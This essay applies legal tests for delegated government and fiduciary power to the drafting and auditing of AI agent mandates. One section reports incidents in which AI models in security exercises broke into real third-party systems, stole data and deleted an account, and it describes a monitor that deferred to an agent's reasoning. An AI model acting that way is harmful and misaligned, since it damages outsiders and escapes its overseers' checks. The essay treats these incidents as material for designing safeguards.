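# Bounding the Authority of AI Agents with the Legal Tests for Delegated Government Power

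## Two questions courts ask about delegated power

Legislatures delegate power by passing statutes that let a minister, a council or an agency do certain things, such as license a trade or deport a foreigner. The statute often leaves the official some discretion, which is room to choose when and how to act. The statute is the grant, a term that also covers a trust deed, a company's articles or any other document that gives someone a power. When someone affected by an official's act complains that the official went too far, judges in common-law countries first ask whether the grant covered the act. If it did, they may also ask whether the official acted for a purpose the grant was meant to serve. Both questions may also be useful for AI agents, which are software systems that act on people's behalf using powers delegated to them.

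The English Court of Appeal needed to ask only the first question in *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies Ltd* (1921). The Food Controller, an official with emergency powers to regulate milk sales, had licensed a dairy to buy milk in four south-western counties on condition that it paid twopence a gallon. The dairy did not pay, and the Attorney-General sued for the money and lost. Lord Justice Atkin held that an official who charges the public must show "in clear terms" that Parliament authorised that particular charge, which the Food Controller could not do. The dairy's agreement to the condition made no difference, and the court did not need to ask why the Food Controller wanted the money.

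A dispute over television licences raised the second question. The price of a British colour licence rose from £12 to £18 on 1 April 1975, and about 24,500 people avoided the increase by taking out a new licence before that date, while their old one was still running. Parliament had not forbidden this. The Home Secretary threatened to revoke the new licences unless the holders paid the £6 difference, as *Some Recent Developments in Judicial Review of Executive Power* (1978) recounts. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 1949 let him revoke a licence by written notice and listed no grounds, but the Court of Appeal ruled against him in *Congreve v Secretary of State for the Home Office* (1976). Lord Denning accepted that the minister could revoke a licence if the holder's cheque had bounced or the holder had broken the licence conditions, but the minister could not use the same power to collect money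 that Parliament had never let him demand.

The Home Office's letters in *Congreve* contained both faults. They demanded £6 without authority, like the twopence charge on milk, and one of the judges cited the milk case. They also threatened to use a real power for the wrong purpose. Anyone applying the two questions therefore has to consider each act separately.

Lord Sumption distinguished the two faults in *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case about a company board that suspended some shareholders' votes shortly before a general meeting. Excess of power, he wrote, means doing something beyond the scope of the instrument "as a matter of construction or implication". (Construction means interpreting the text.) Abuse of power means doing something within that scope "for an improper reason". Lawyers also call the first fault *ultra vires* in the narrow sense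 and the second improper purpose.

Judges need different evidence for the two faults. To find an excess of power, a judge needs the grant and a record of what the official did. A good motive does not make the act lawful. In *Attorney-General v Fulham Corporation* (1921), a council had statutory power to run a wash house where people washed their own clothes. It began letting customers leave clothes for its staff to wash, and the court stopped it, however convenient the customers may have found the service. To find an improper purpose, a judge also needs the official's reason. The test depends on what the people who acted were trying to achieve, and Lord Sumption accepted that this makes it "necessarily subjective". Their own account of their purpose is not conclusive. In *Regina v Governor of Brixton Prison, ex parte Soblen* (1963), a deportation case, Lord Denning said that an act is unlawful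 if the minister professes an authorised purpose while in fact pursuing another.

Courts still ask both questions. On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise the President to impose tariffs, some of which had reached 145%, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The issue was the same as in the milk case, but on a larger scale.

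### What judges review, and what they leave alone

Judicial review is the procedure in which a court examines whether a public official acted lawfully, and it is narrower than an appeal. Preston (2006), in *Judicial review of illegality and irrationality of administrative decisions in Australia*, builds on a well-known statement by Justice Brennan of the High Court of Australia that judges declare and enforce the legal limits of a power, while the merits of the decision belong to the official who holds it. A judge therefore may not cancel a planning permit just because she thinks it foolish. Preston, the chief judge of an environmental court, concedes that the boundary between legality and merits is porous, and warns that disappointed applicants may disguise a complaint about the merits as one about legality.

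Courts are least likely to overstep on the first question, whether a power exists. The court decides this itself and owes the official no deference. Preston quotes an English judge's remark that "there are no marks for trying hard but getting the answer wrong". Improper purpose is one of a group of faults, known as *ultra vires* in the broad sense, that require the judge to look more closely at how the official reached the decision. Preston thinks courts are most at risk here of substituting their own decision for the official's. Anyone who audits an AI agent runs the same risk, because it's easy to call a purpose improper just because one dislikes the result.

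Courts ask the second question even when a statute grants power in wide terms. In *Roncarelli v Duplessis* (1959), Justice Rand of the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that in public regulation there is "no such thing as absolute and untrammelled" discretion. *Witnessing Arbitrariness*, a study of the case, opens with this passage. A legislature that wants to let an official act for any reason has to say so expressly. Otherwise judges infer the permitted purposes from the nature of the statute. The television licence holders could therefore win even though the Act put no express limit on the minister's power to revoke.

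When the official loses, the court usually sets the decision aside, so it no longer counts and the licence is restored. The court has not convicted the official of anything, and it need not find that anyone lied or took a bribe. In a 1958 judgment that the Estates Gazette quotes, Lord Denning said that planning authorities may not use their powers for an ulterior object, however desirable they think it in the public interest, and that a court can step in "however bona fide" the misuse.

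### Trustees and directors

The rule about purposes is older than modern administrative law. It began as a rule about private trusts in the Court of Chancery, which administered the body of law called equity. A typical deed might let one family member choose which of the children would receive a fund. If he chose a child who had promised to give half of it back to him, he followed the words of the deed but defeated its purpose, and Chancery would undo the choice. The first reported cases date from 1754 and 1758, though by 1758 the judge already thought that "no point was better established".

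Chancery lawyers called this "fraud on a power", a name Lord Sumption considered rather inappropriate because the rule doesn't require fraud. Lord Parker explained in 1915 that the phrase means only that someone exercised a power for a purpose, or with an intention, that the instrument that granted it did not justify. The person need not have done anything dishonest or immoral.

Company law adopted the rule for directors. Since 2006 a British statute has required them to "only exercise powers for the purposes for which they are conferred", but courts have applied the rule since the nineteenth century. In *Cannon v Trask* (1875) the directors had the power to set the date of the general meeting, but the judge held that they could not properly choose a time when they knew hostile shareholders were unable to attend. In *Hogg v Cramphorn*, reported in 1967, the judge held that a board could not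 issue shares to defeat a takeover bid, even if it sincerely believed the company was better off under its existing management. Directors also had to act in the company's interest, but doing so did not excuse using a power for the wrong purpose.

These private cases matter here as much as the ones about ministers, and in some ways they are closer to the problem of AI agents. Through a trust deed or a set of company articles, identifiable people give limited powers to someone who will act for them. In the company cases, directors repeatedly use their powers to steer decisions that belong to the people they answer to, which resembles the worry that an AI system will interfere with its own oversight.

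### AI agents and where their authority comes from

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, to complete a task. Given a goal, it makes a plan and carries it out with limited human involvement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts an agent, which can run an online phishing campaign, with a chatbot, which can only explain how to run one. OpenAI's Operator, an early consumer agent released in January 2025, could order groceries or book a flight by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. An agent's principal is the person or body that it acts for and that sets its limits.

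An agent gets its authority from instructions, credentials and tool permissions. The instructions include the user's request and usually longer standing directions from the company that deployed the agent. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that make other computer systems treat the agent's requests as coming from an account holder. Tool permissions are settings that fix which functions the agent can call, for example allowing it to read a mailbox but not send from it. Only the instructions describe what the principal wants done, while credentials and permissions determine which actions will succeed.

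Suppose a shop sets up an agent to handle complaints and tells it that it may refund up to £50, at its discretion, to put a complaint right. The payment tool accepts refunds of any size. If the agent refunds £400, the payment goes through, but this is an excess of power because the agent had technical permission without the authority. Now suppose it refunds £40 to a customer who has complained, but does so to get a bad review taken down. The amount is within the limit and the customer had a complaint, so the only possible fault is the refund's purpose.

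Tamar Frankel, a scholar of the law of fiduciaries (people who hold power for someone else's benefit), described the general problem in 1983. In a passage quoted by Kolt, she wrote that the purpose for which a fiduciary may use delegated power is "narrower than the purposes for which he is capable of using ...". Engineers can close part of this gap. The shop should cap its payment tool at £50 so that the £400 refund fails. But this cap won't stop the £40 refund, and the payment system receives the same request whether the agent is making amends or buying silence, because a payment request doesn't include the reason for the refund.

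The shop could remove the agent's discretion altogether by having a person approve each refund, but it would then lose most of what it wanted an agent for. Kolt notes that this trade-off, in which close control of an agent undermines the point of having one, runs through the whole literature on delegation. Instructions also can't cover every situation. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user hasn't said which platform to use, what sorts of deal to make, or which customers the agent may approach and how. The agent therefore has to exercise discretion, much as the Home Secretary did under an Act that gave him a power to revoke without specifying when to use it.

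The second question is hard to apply to AI agents because Lord Sumption's test depends on a state of mind, and it is far from clear what would count as one in an agent. Kolt describes the related problem of finding out what an agent "knows" as an open scientific question. The first question avoids this difficulty because it compares a text with an act. One question may well work better for software than the other, so it would be a mistake to accept or reject them together.

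### What would make a test workable

The practical question is whether the people who set and check an agent's limits can use these legal tests. One person writes the mandate, the written grant that sets out the agent's task, its powers, and the limits and purposes of those powers. Another may later read the trace, the record of the agent's run, including its messages, tool calls and their results. A test is workable if they can state it in advance, different assessors mostly agree when they apply it, the evidence it needs is available to them, and they can tolerate the errors it produces.

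Courts often enforce limits on delegated power that were not stated in advance. The 1949 Act did not tell the Home Secretary what counted as a good reason for revoking a licence, and he found out that his reason was not good enough only when he lost in court. A legal system can tolerate this because officials have lawyers and one ruling guides many later decisions. It is much less useful to someone configuring an agent, because a limit that emerges only in the audit comes too late to guide the run.

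*Congreve* shows that assessors can disagree about the same evidence. The first judge to hear the case, Justice Phillips, found for the Home Office. He thought it had let the licence holder choose between paying the £6 for a full year, taking out a new licence at the new rate after eight months, and no longer watching television. The Court of Appeal read the same correspondence as a demand for money, because none of those options gave the holder the twelve months he had already paid for. Judges settle such disagreements by appeal, which can be slow. In *Eclairs*, five Supreme Court justices heard two days of argument about one board's decision and gave judgment more than six months later. An organisation that runs an agent thousands of times a day needs a test that two ordinary reviewers, each working alone with the same mandate and trace, would usually answer the same way, and it can measure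 how often they do.

In *Congreve*, the Home Office had put its aim in writing. Evidence of purpose will often be harder to find. An agent's trace may include passages of reasoning, but the mention of an unauthorised end doesn't prove that the agent acted on it. Preston cites an Australian judge who said that a decision-maker may "pick up a red herring, turn it over and examine it", so long as it does not affect the decision. A trace that doesn't mention an unauthorised end proves little either. An official with an ulterior purpose seldom writes it down, and an auditor can't assume that a trace records everything that shaped a choice.

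Any test will sometimes condemn a proper act or pass an improper one, and how much an error matters depends on what follows from the finding. If a court wrongly sets aside a licensing decision, the official can usually decide again, but if an automatic check wrongly halts an agent halfway through a job, the principal loses the work. After enough false alarms, somebody will switch the check off. Missed faults can do even more harm where nobody can reverse the act. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene before it is complete. A test with a one-in-ten error rate might be good enough for choosing which traces a person should read, but reckless as the only safeguard on an agent with access to a bank account.

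## Deciding whether an act was within the power granted

The 1921 milk case was easy because the Food Controller could not point to any words that authorised the charge. Usually an official can point to some words, and the judge has to decide how much they authorise. Judges read the words in context and ask whether an act the words leave out is incidental to one they cover. For a serious power, they look for clear words. If the power depends on a fact, they check the fact. They don't let the holder of a power decide its limits. No court works through these tests as a checklist, and many cases are decided on one point alone, but the order suits anyone reviewing what an AI agent did.

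### Reading the words in context

The tariff case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), depended on two words in the emergency powers Act. Once the President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the Act lets him "regulate" the "importation" of foreign goods. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs to deal with both. Six of the nine justices rejected his government's argument that tariffs are a way of regulating imports, though in ordinary speech they may well be.

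They relied on the context of the two words. "Regulate" is one of nine verbs in the provision, along with "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", and none of the others concerns raising money. Many statutes let an agency regulate something, but the government could not name one where that included a power to tax. It conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates securities trading, cannot tax trades. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, and "regulate" applies to exports in the same sentence, so reading it to include taxes would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

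The government also argued that because the Act lets the President ban imports altogether, it must let him do something milder. The Court replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue from domestic importers.

Instructions for AI agents often use verbs such as "manage" and "handle", which are at least as broad as "regulate". A reviewer deciding whether "manage the mailing list" covers buying a second list can look at the neighbouring words and the wording of the organisation's other mandates. If those mandates mention spending separately whenever they allow it, "manage" probably doesn't include it. Here too, permission for a severe act doesn't imply permission for a milder one. An agent allowed to suspend a late-paying customer's account isn't therefore allowed to charge the customer a fee to keep it open, even if the customer would prefer the fee.

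### Acts incidental to a power

No grant lists everything its holder will need to do. In *Attorney-General v Great Eastern Railway* (1880), a railway company created by statute had agreed to supply rolling stock to a neighbouring line. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to block the agreement. Lord Selborne said judges should apply the *ultra vires* rule reasonably and allow "whatever may fairly be regarded as incidental to, or consequential upon" what the legislature had authorised, unless the legislature had expressly forbidden it.

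A century later some banks relied on this idea and lost. An interest-rate swap is a contract in which two parties pay each other interest on the same notional sum at different rates, typically one fixed and one variable, so that each gains or loses as rates move. English councils took up swaps in the early 1980s, partly because swaps could bring in upfront cash that central government's financial controls did not cover. No statute mentioned swaps. When an auditor challenged one London council's swaps, the banks relied on a section of the Local Government Act 1972 that let councils do things incidental to their functions. According to Maitland Chambers' case summary, *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC (1991)*, they argued that the section covered swaps meant to replace or re-profile interest the council already owed.

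In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), Lord Templeman gave the leading speech in the House of Lords and held that councils had no power to make swaps at all. Borrowing was a council function, but the Act also set out a detailed code for how councils could borrow, and an implied power to make swaps was inconsistent with that code. He said that a power is not incidental merely because it is "convenient or desirable or profitable". Until then the market had assumed that swaps were within councils' powers and that dealing with councils carried no risk, but this widely shared assumption did not give councils the power. The judges recalled the assumption in *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996), a later House of Lords case about getting the money back.

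Later in 1991, in *McCarthy & Stone v Richmond*, the same court considered a £25 fee that Richmond council, also in London, charged developers for an informal meeting about their plans. The judges accepted that giving advice was incidental to the council's planning functions. But charging for the advice was incidental only to giving it, not to the functions themselves, so the council had no power to charge.

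An AI agent needs implied authority too, as human agents have under agency law, or it would have to ask before opening a file. The complaints agent from the shop example may look up an order and write to the courier, although its mandate mentions neither, because it could hardly settle complaints otherwise. A paid subscription to a parcel-tracking service might well be useful, but usefulness isn't enough, as Lord Templeman pointed out. The £25 case matters for long runs, in which each action can sensibly make the next one possible, yet the last may have little to do with the task. A reviewer should therefore compare every act with the task in the mandate, not with the act before it. If the shop has written a purchasing procedure, the agent can't avoid it by calling a purchase incidental.

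### Clear words for grave powers

Some acts are so serious that general words cannot authorize them, even when the words seem to cover them. English judges call this the principle of legality. In *ex parte Simms* (1999), prison authorities had relied on general rules about visits to stop journalists publishing interviews with prisoners who said they were innocent. The House of Lords ruled the blanket ban unlawful, and Lord Hoffmann said, "Fundamental rights cannot be overridden by general or ambiguous words."

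Under a related American rule, the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must show clear authorisation from Congress. Rules of this type are called clear-statement rules. In *West Virginia v EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had a statutory power to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and claimed that this let it shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. The words could bear that meaning, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim because it did not believe that Congress would hand over so large a decision in so vague a phrase.

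In his opinion in the tariff case, Justice Gorsuch argued that judges have long treated delegated power this way. In 1786 the Company of Cutlers, which had broad statutory authority over its members, seized some forks that it thought badly made. Lord Mansfield held the seizure unlawful because confiscating goods was an "extraordinary power" that Parliament had not expressly given the company. In 1857 an Alabama court considered a town whose charter let it license liquor sellers, and which had set the price of a licence at $1,000. The court held that this amounted to a ban, which the charter gave the town no power to impose.

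The justices also argued about a hypothetical from Justice Barrett, in which a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett and Gorsuch agreed that she has probably gone too far, even though the trip fits the literal instruction. Barrett thought this was how people understand instructions in context, and that different context, such as park tickets left on the counter, could support the opposite conclusion. Gorsuch thought the conclusion depended on a rule about delegation, since nobody would object if the other parent had taken the same trip on the same instruction. Either way, an AI agent with a working payment tool and a one-line prompt is in much the same position as the babysitter.

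An AI agent should need express authority from its principal for acts that are irreversible, cost a lot or affect outsiders. Gorsuch observed that a private principal can at least withdraw an agent's authority after it oversteps, whereas Congress may have to overcome a presidential veto to recover a power. On that reasoning, people who run AI agents can be fairly relaxed about acts they can reverse, but withdrawing an agent's authority does not restore a deleted database. Quantity also matters, as the Alabama case shows. Permission to email customers about their complaints hardly covers sending one message to all 40,000 of them.

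### Facts on which a power depends

A statute may grant a power only if some fact is true, even when its words are clear. Lawyers call such a fact a precedent fact. The Immigration Act 1971 let officers detain and remove an "illegal entrant", and in *ex parte Khawaja*, reported in 1984, the Home Office said that two men had entered Britain by deception. The House of Lords had held a few years earlier that a court should ask only whether the officer had reasonable grounds for believing that someone was an illegal entrant, but it now departed from that ruling. Parliament had given officers power over people who were illegal entrants, not over everyone whom an officer reasonably believed to be one. The judges therefore had to decide for themselves whether each man was an illegal entrant, and the Home Office had to prove that he was. It succeeded against Khawaja and failed against the other man,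 Khera.

Some statutes make the official's own view the condition for using a power. In the *Tameside* case (1976), the education secretary could overrule a council if he was "satisfied" that it was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary lost, but under this kind of statute an official who inquires properly and still gets the facts wrong may have acted within his power.

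The author of a mandate can make a power depend on a fact or on whether the agent has reasonable grounds to believe it. If an agent may refund a customer "when the parcel was lost", a refund obtained with a forged courier notice is outside its power. If it may do so "when it has reasonable grounds to think the parcel was lost", the same refund may be within it. The second wording is fairer to the agent, if fairness applies to agents, but it puts the risk of error on the shop. That risk is tolerable for a £40 refund, but the power should depend on the fact when a mistake would harm a third party.

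### The models that believed they were in a simulation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which mistakes affected outsiders. It had given the models capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open, and they entered real systems belonging to other organisations.

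Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system after its own target had shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar after accidentally making its target unreachable. It had first tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work.

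Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the incidents and treated them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that view, finding both recklessness and reasoning biased towards whatever let the model continue.

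Whether the belief was reasonable does not affect whether the models had the power to act. They had authority to attack machines that belonged to the exercise, and these machines did not. On the reasoning in *Khawaja*, all four incidents were excesses of power, and would have been even if the evidence had fooled everyone. The prompts described a fictional scenario with a particular target, so they should not be read literally as covering any machine within reach, even though none of them stated which systems were in scope or limited where the models could search. Breaking into a stranger's computer is a very clear example of an act that needs express words to authorise it. Anthropic could not have authorised it anyway, because nobody can delegate a power they do not have.

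Belief does matter when somebody has to decide what went wrong and what to change. Lord Diplock's question in *Tameside* is useful here, and none of the models does well on it. Mythos 5 never tested systematically whether its surroundings were real. Anthropic later showed each output from the run, on its own, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way in its recorded reasoning. The internal research model investigated at length but reached the wrong answer. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a fresh copy treated 66% that way. It stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, but this may have been luck, because it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point.

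Opus 4.7 is the most instructive of the four because its reasoning described the target as a real company with real users. It still treated the company as part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable, mistaking the ability to act for permission. When researchers replayed key moments of the run, the model's reasoning raised the question of ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time. With no change to what it saw, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old left the figure at about 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was limited to reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator stopped the behaviour completely.

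These are small experiments on edited transcripts, often graded by other models, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The pattern does suggest that the inquiry an agent owes is mainly about permission. A clever model can speculate for a very long time about whether a system is real, as the internal research model did, but it can check whether its mandate shows who gave permission to enter that system. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authority, and whether the grant covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had none. Asking about the source of authority won't always work, though. The early Opus 4.6, asked what gave it authority, always answered that the exercise did.

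In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had lost its target or failed to find the answer in it. An agent does not gain authority because its task is impossible. Sometimes it only needs a way to stop working on the task. When researchers gave the internal model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every rerun that started from the point where it had lost its target.

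### Who decides where a power ends

For forty years, American courts gave agencies some say over the limits of their own power. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024). In that case, a federal agency had required herring boats to carry observers and pay their wages, under a statute that provided for observers but did not clearly make these boats pay. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The agency's view can persuade them but does not bind them. Congress may also leave a matter to an agency's discretion, in which case judges decide where that discretion ends.

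In the tariff case, the government argued that the President needed only to declare an emergency to gain the power to impose tariffs, and that no court could review the declaration. That would in effect have let him decide when he had the power.

An AI agent must constantly interpret its mandate to be useful, but this becomes dangerous when whoever checks the agent accepts its interpretation. Anthropic tested one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when the agent's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it could read the reasoning, which convinced it that everything was simulated. The monitor deferred to the agent much as courts used to defer to agencies under *Chevron*.

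Monitors should still read an agent's reasoning. In the internal research model's case, the same monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written down that it was causing harm. The rule in *Loper Bright* fits both results. A checker should read the agent's account of its authority as evidence, then use the mandate and the facts to decide whether the act was authorized.

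A principal also cannot rely on telling the agent its limits once. When researchers gave Mythos 5 a reminder that only named systems were in scope, it stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if three of its own turns had followed. Important limits therefore have to be enforced by something other than the agent's own reading of them.

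### Whether the test is too elastic

Critics of these rules say that judges can stretch "incidental" and "major" to reach whatever result they want, and there is plenty of support for this in the cases. In *Hazell*, the first court ruled against the swaps, the Court of Appeal held that the power to do incidental things could cover them, and the House of Lords agreed with the first court. In the tariff case, Gorsuch accused Justice Kagan and two colleagues of reading broad words narrowly after reading them generously in earlier cases, when agencies wanted to require vaccinations or cancel student debt. Kagan answered that ordinary interpretation will favour officials under some statutes and not under others.

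Gorsuch and the main dissent used almost the same four clues to decide whether Congress had clearly authorised the tariffs: whether the claimed power was new, how earlier governments had read the statute, whether the matter suited the President's expertise, and whether the wording was oblique. Both were experienced judges working from the same record, yet they agreed only about expertise. Two reviewers with an agent's trace may not agree much more often, which is a worry for anyone who wants a repeatable test.

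Some of this disagreement is less damaging than it looks. Cases reach a supreme court because they are hard, so they are weak evidence of how often judges would differ over ordinary ones. People can also reach the same answer for different reasons. In the tariff case, six justices agreed on the result, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan and two others thought it unnecessary because the government's argument failed the normal test of reading words in context.

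A principal is also freer than a court to set rules about how power is granted. Barrett objected that judges have no business making Congress speak with special clarity when the most natural reading of a statute already grants the power. That is a serious objection to a rule that judges impose on a legislature, but it doesn't apply to a principal who writes the same rule into its own mandate. The principal can also replace "major" with figures. One American tariff statute caps the President's surcharge at 15% and its duration at 150 days, so checking whether he has exceeded either limit doesn't require a theory of major questions.

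An old rule about town councils can help with the acts that remain in dispute. Judge Dillon's nineteenth-century treatise on municipal corporations, which Gorsuch quotes, stated that courts resolve any reasonable doubt about a power against the corporation. If the mandate adopts this rule for grave acts, an act counts as outside the agent's power when two careful reviewers can't agree on it, because it was not clearly authorised. The rule would be a bad one for small acts, because an agent that stopped at every doubt would be very annoying. Developers feel pressure to prevent this. Anthropic reports that the version of Mythos 5 it chose to release had been trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, and that its employees found that version much more usable.

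Judicial disagreement is therefore a good reason to define "incidental" and "major" in a mandate, but not to abandon the test. For grave acts, the principal can list what needs express authority and treat doubt as a refusal. For small, reversible acts, it can tolerate some inconsistency. The hard cases lie in between, such as an agent signing its principal up for a cheap annual contract. For these, the organisation can give two reviewers the same traces and add the acts they disagree about to the list.

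## Writing an AI agent's mandate

Much of the trouble in the last section came from how the grants were written. Congress used the word "regulate" without settling whether it covered taxes, and Anthropic's prompts did not list the systems that its models could attack. Someone writing a mandate for an AI agent can settle many such questions beforehand. Courts have ruled on how much guidance a legislature must give when it delegates a power, and on whether the recipient may pass that power on. Their rulings suggest clauses for a mandate, though each clause has a drawback.

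### A purpose that guides decisions

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not give it away. Congress may still leave officials some discretion if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, as the Supreme Court put it in *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). In that case, Congress had let the President work out how much to adjust import duties, but had required the adjustments to make up the difference between American and foreign production costs.

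The leading modern case on how much guidance a delegation of power must include is the US Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges phone companies for a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. In early 2022 the charge was 25.2% of a company's projected revenue. The statute sets no rate or cap and requires only that the FCC collect a "sufficient" amount. Six of the nine justices found that this gave the FCC enough guidance.

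Justice Kagan asked whether Congress had made clear "the general policy" and "the boundaries" of the agency's authority, and whether courts and the public could tell if the agency had kept to them. She read "sufficient" as setting a maximum as well as a minimum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would exceed the request by ordering 500 boxes of pizza. How much is sufficient depends on what the money is for, and Congress restricted that too. The FCC may subsidise only services that are essential and affordable and that a substantial majority of households already buy.

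The challengers wanted the statute to include a numerical limit. Kagan replied that a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would contain a number but provide no guidance. Spending limits for AI agents can have the same problem. An agent that may spend up to £5,000 at a time, with no stated purpose, may spend it on anything. But numbers are much easier to check than purposes, and a mandate can include both.

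The Court has struck down only two statutes for lack of guidance, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of petroleum products but gave no criterion for when he should. The other let him approve codes of conduct for all of American industry, guided by little more than general aims such as expanding the economy. Telling an AI agent to "manage procurement" resembles the first statute, and telling it to "help the laboratory succeed" resembles the second.

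A guiding standard can still apply when circumstances change. Congress described the subsidised service as "evolving", and Kagan pointed out that if it had promised a landline in every home, the programme would be obsolete by now. But passing an American court's test is weak evidence that a standard is well drafted, because nearly all standards pass. The Court has even accepted "public interest", because the rest of the statute gave the phrase a narrower meaning. A one-paragraph prompt has no such surrounding text to narrow a vague phrase. The Court also expects more guidance where the power is greater. The same seems right for agents, so one that signs leases should get more guidance than one that reorders gloves.

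### Purposes that limit nothing

People who deploy a general-purpose agent may define its purpose broadly because they don't yet know what it will be useful for. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists overly broad purposes among the new risks of agentic AI. Data protection law requires an organisation to specify why it is collecting personal information and restricts later uses that don't fit that purpose. The restriction achieves nothing if the stated purpose covers every task an agent might take on. The ICO's January 2026 report presents its early thinking and is expressly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. Law firms have nevertheless based advice on it. Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting a specific purpose for each processing activity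 and not widening it just because the system can do more.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, think the ICO's worry is confused. They argue that an agent's purpose can't be too wide independently of its programming, because its standing instructions and tools strictly limit that purpose. If an agent reads more personal data than it needs, they say, a developer failed to restrict its access. They are right about who is responsible, and restricting access is often the best remedy. But a developer can write standing instructions that are themselves too wide, which is what worries the ICO. Restricting an agent's tools also can't prevent every misuse, as the shop's £40 refund showed.

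One way to test a purpose is to look for an action that the agent's tools allow but the purpose forbids. "Support the laboratory's research" fails this test because even a new coffee machine arguably supports research. "Keep the laboratory stocked at the lowest total cost" rules out both the coffee machine and buying three years' worth of gloves to use up a budget. A purpose can also be too narrow, as when an agent told to pay the lowest price buys gloves that tear.

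### Listed powers and general clauses

The British government's 1947 scheme to give dock workers more regular employment defined the National Dock Labour Board's functions with both a general clause and a list. The general clause included "all such activities and operations as further the objects of the Scheme". A list of particular functions followed, "without prejudice to the generality" of that clause. *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a decision of the England and Wales Court of Appeal, sets out the wording.

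With this drafting, the list only gives examples, and the objects of the scheme set the limits. That suits a permanent public body, which will face problems nobody thought to list, but it suits an AI agent badly. A reviewer would have to decide whether each of the agent's acts furthered its objects, and a capable model can argue that almost anything does. A reviewer can check an act against a list much more easily, and engineers can turn many of the entries into tool permissions.

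However, a list may exclude steps that its author would have accepted, because detailed terms can rule out implied powers, as in the swaps case. A sensible compromise is to list every power to spend money, contact outsiders or change important records, and to allow minor steps needed to use those powers. The mandate should also make clear that the purpose clause controls how the agent uses its listed powers and does not add to them.

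The agent may need working rules of its own, such as reordering gloves on Mondays. The mandate could follow the FCC's statute, which lets the agency adopt additional principles only if they are consistent with the rest of the statute. The agency therefore cannot use them to enlarge its authority.

Rules can also be too rigid. English courts let an official who has discretion adopt a general policy, but the official must remain willing to listen to someone with something new to say. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy, on condition that the ministry would still consider unusual cases. An AI agent should be able to raise unusual cases with a person, but it should not grant exceptions to its own limits, because a spending limit doesn't constrain an agent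 that can waive it.

### Matters that the principal keeps

Some decisions should stay with people. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs*, draws this lesson from administrative law and applies it to a much larger problem, using AI to help regulate AI. He suggests delegating only for specific, limited purposes and ruling out delegation in some areas. His candidates include the thresholds at which an AI system counts as critically dangerous and the military's use of autonomous AI, which people should design themselves or closely supervise. A laboratory might reserve decisions about new suppliers, hazardous chemicals and long contracts for its staff.

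An express reservation stops an agent from reasoning that a reserved act is incidental to a permitted one. But every approval takes someone's time, and people who approve forty requests a day soon stop reading them. It makes sense to reserve the acts for which the last section would require clear words (those that are irreversible, expensive or likely to affect outsiders) and to let the agent do the rest without approval.

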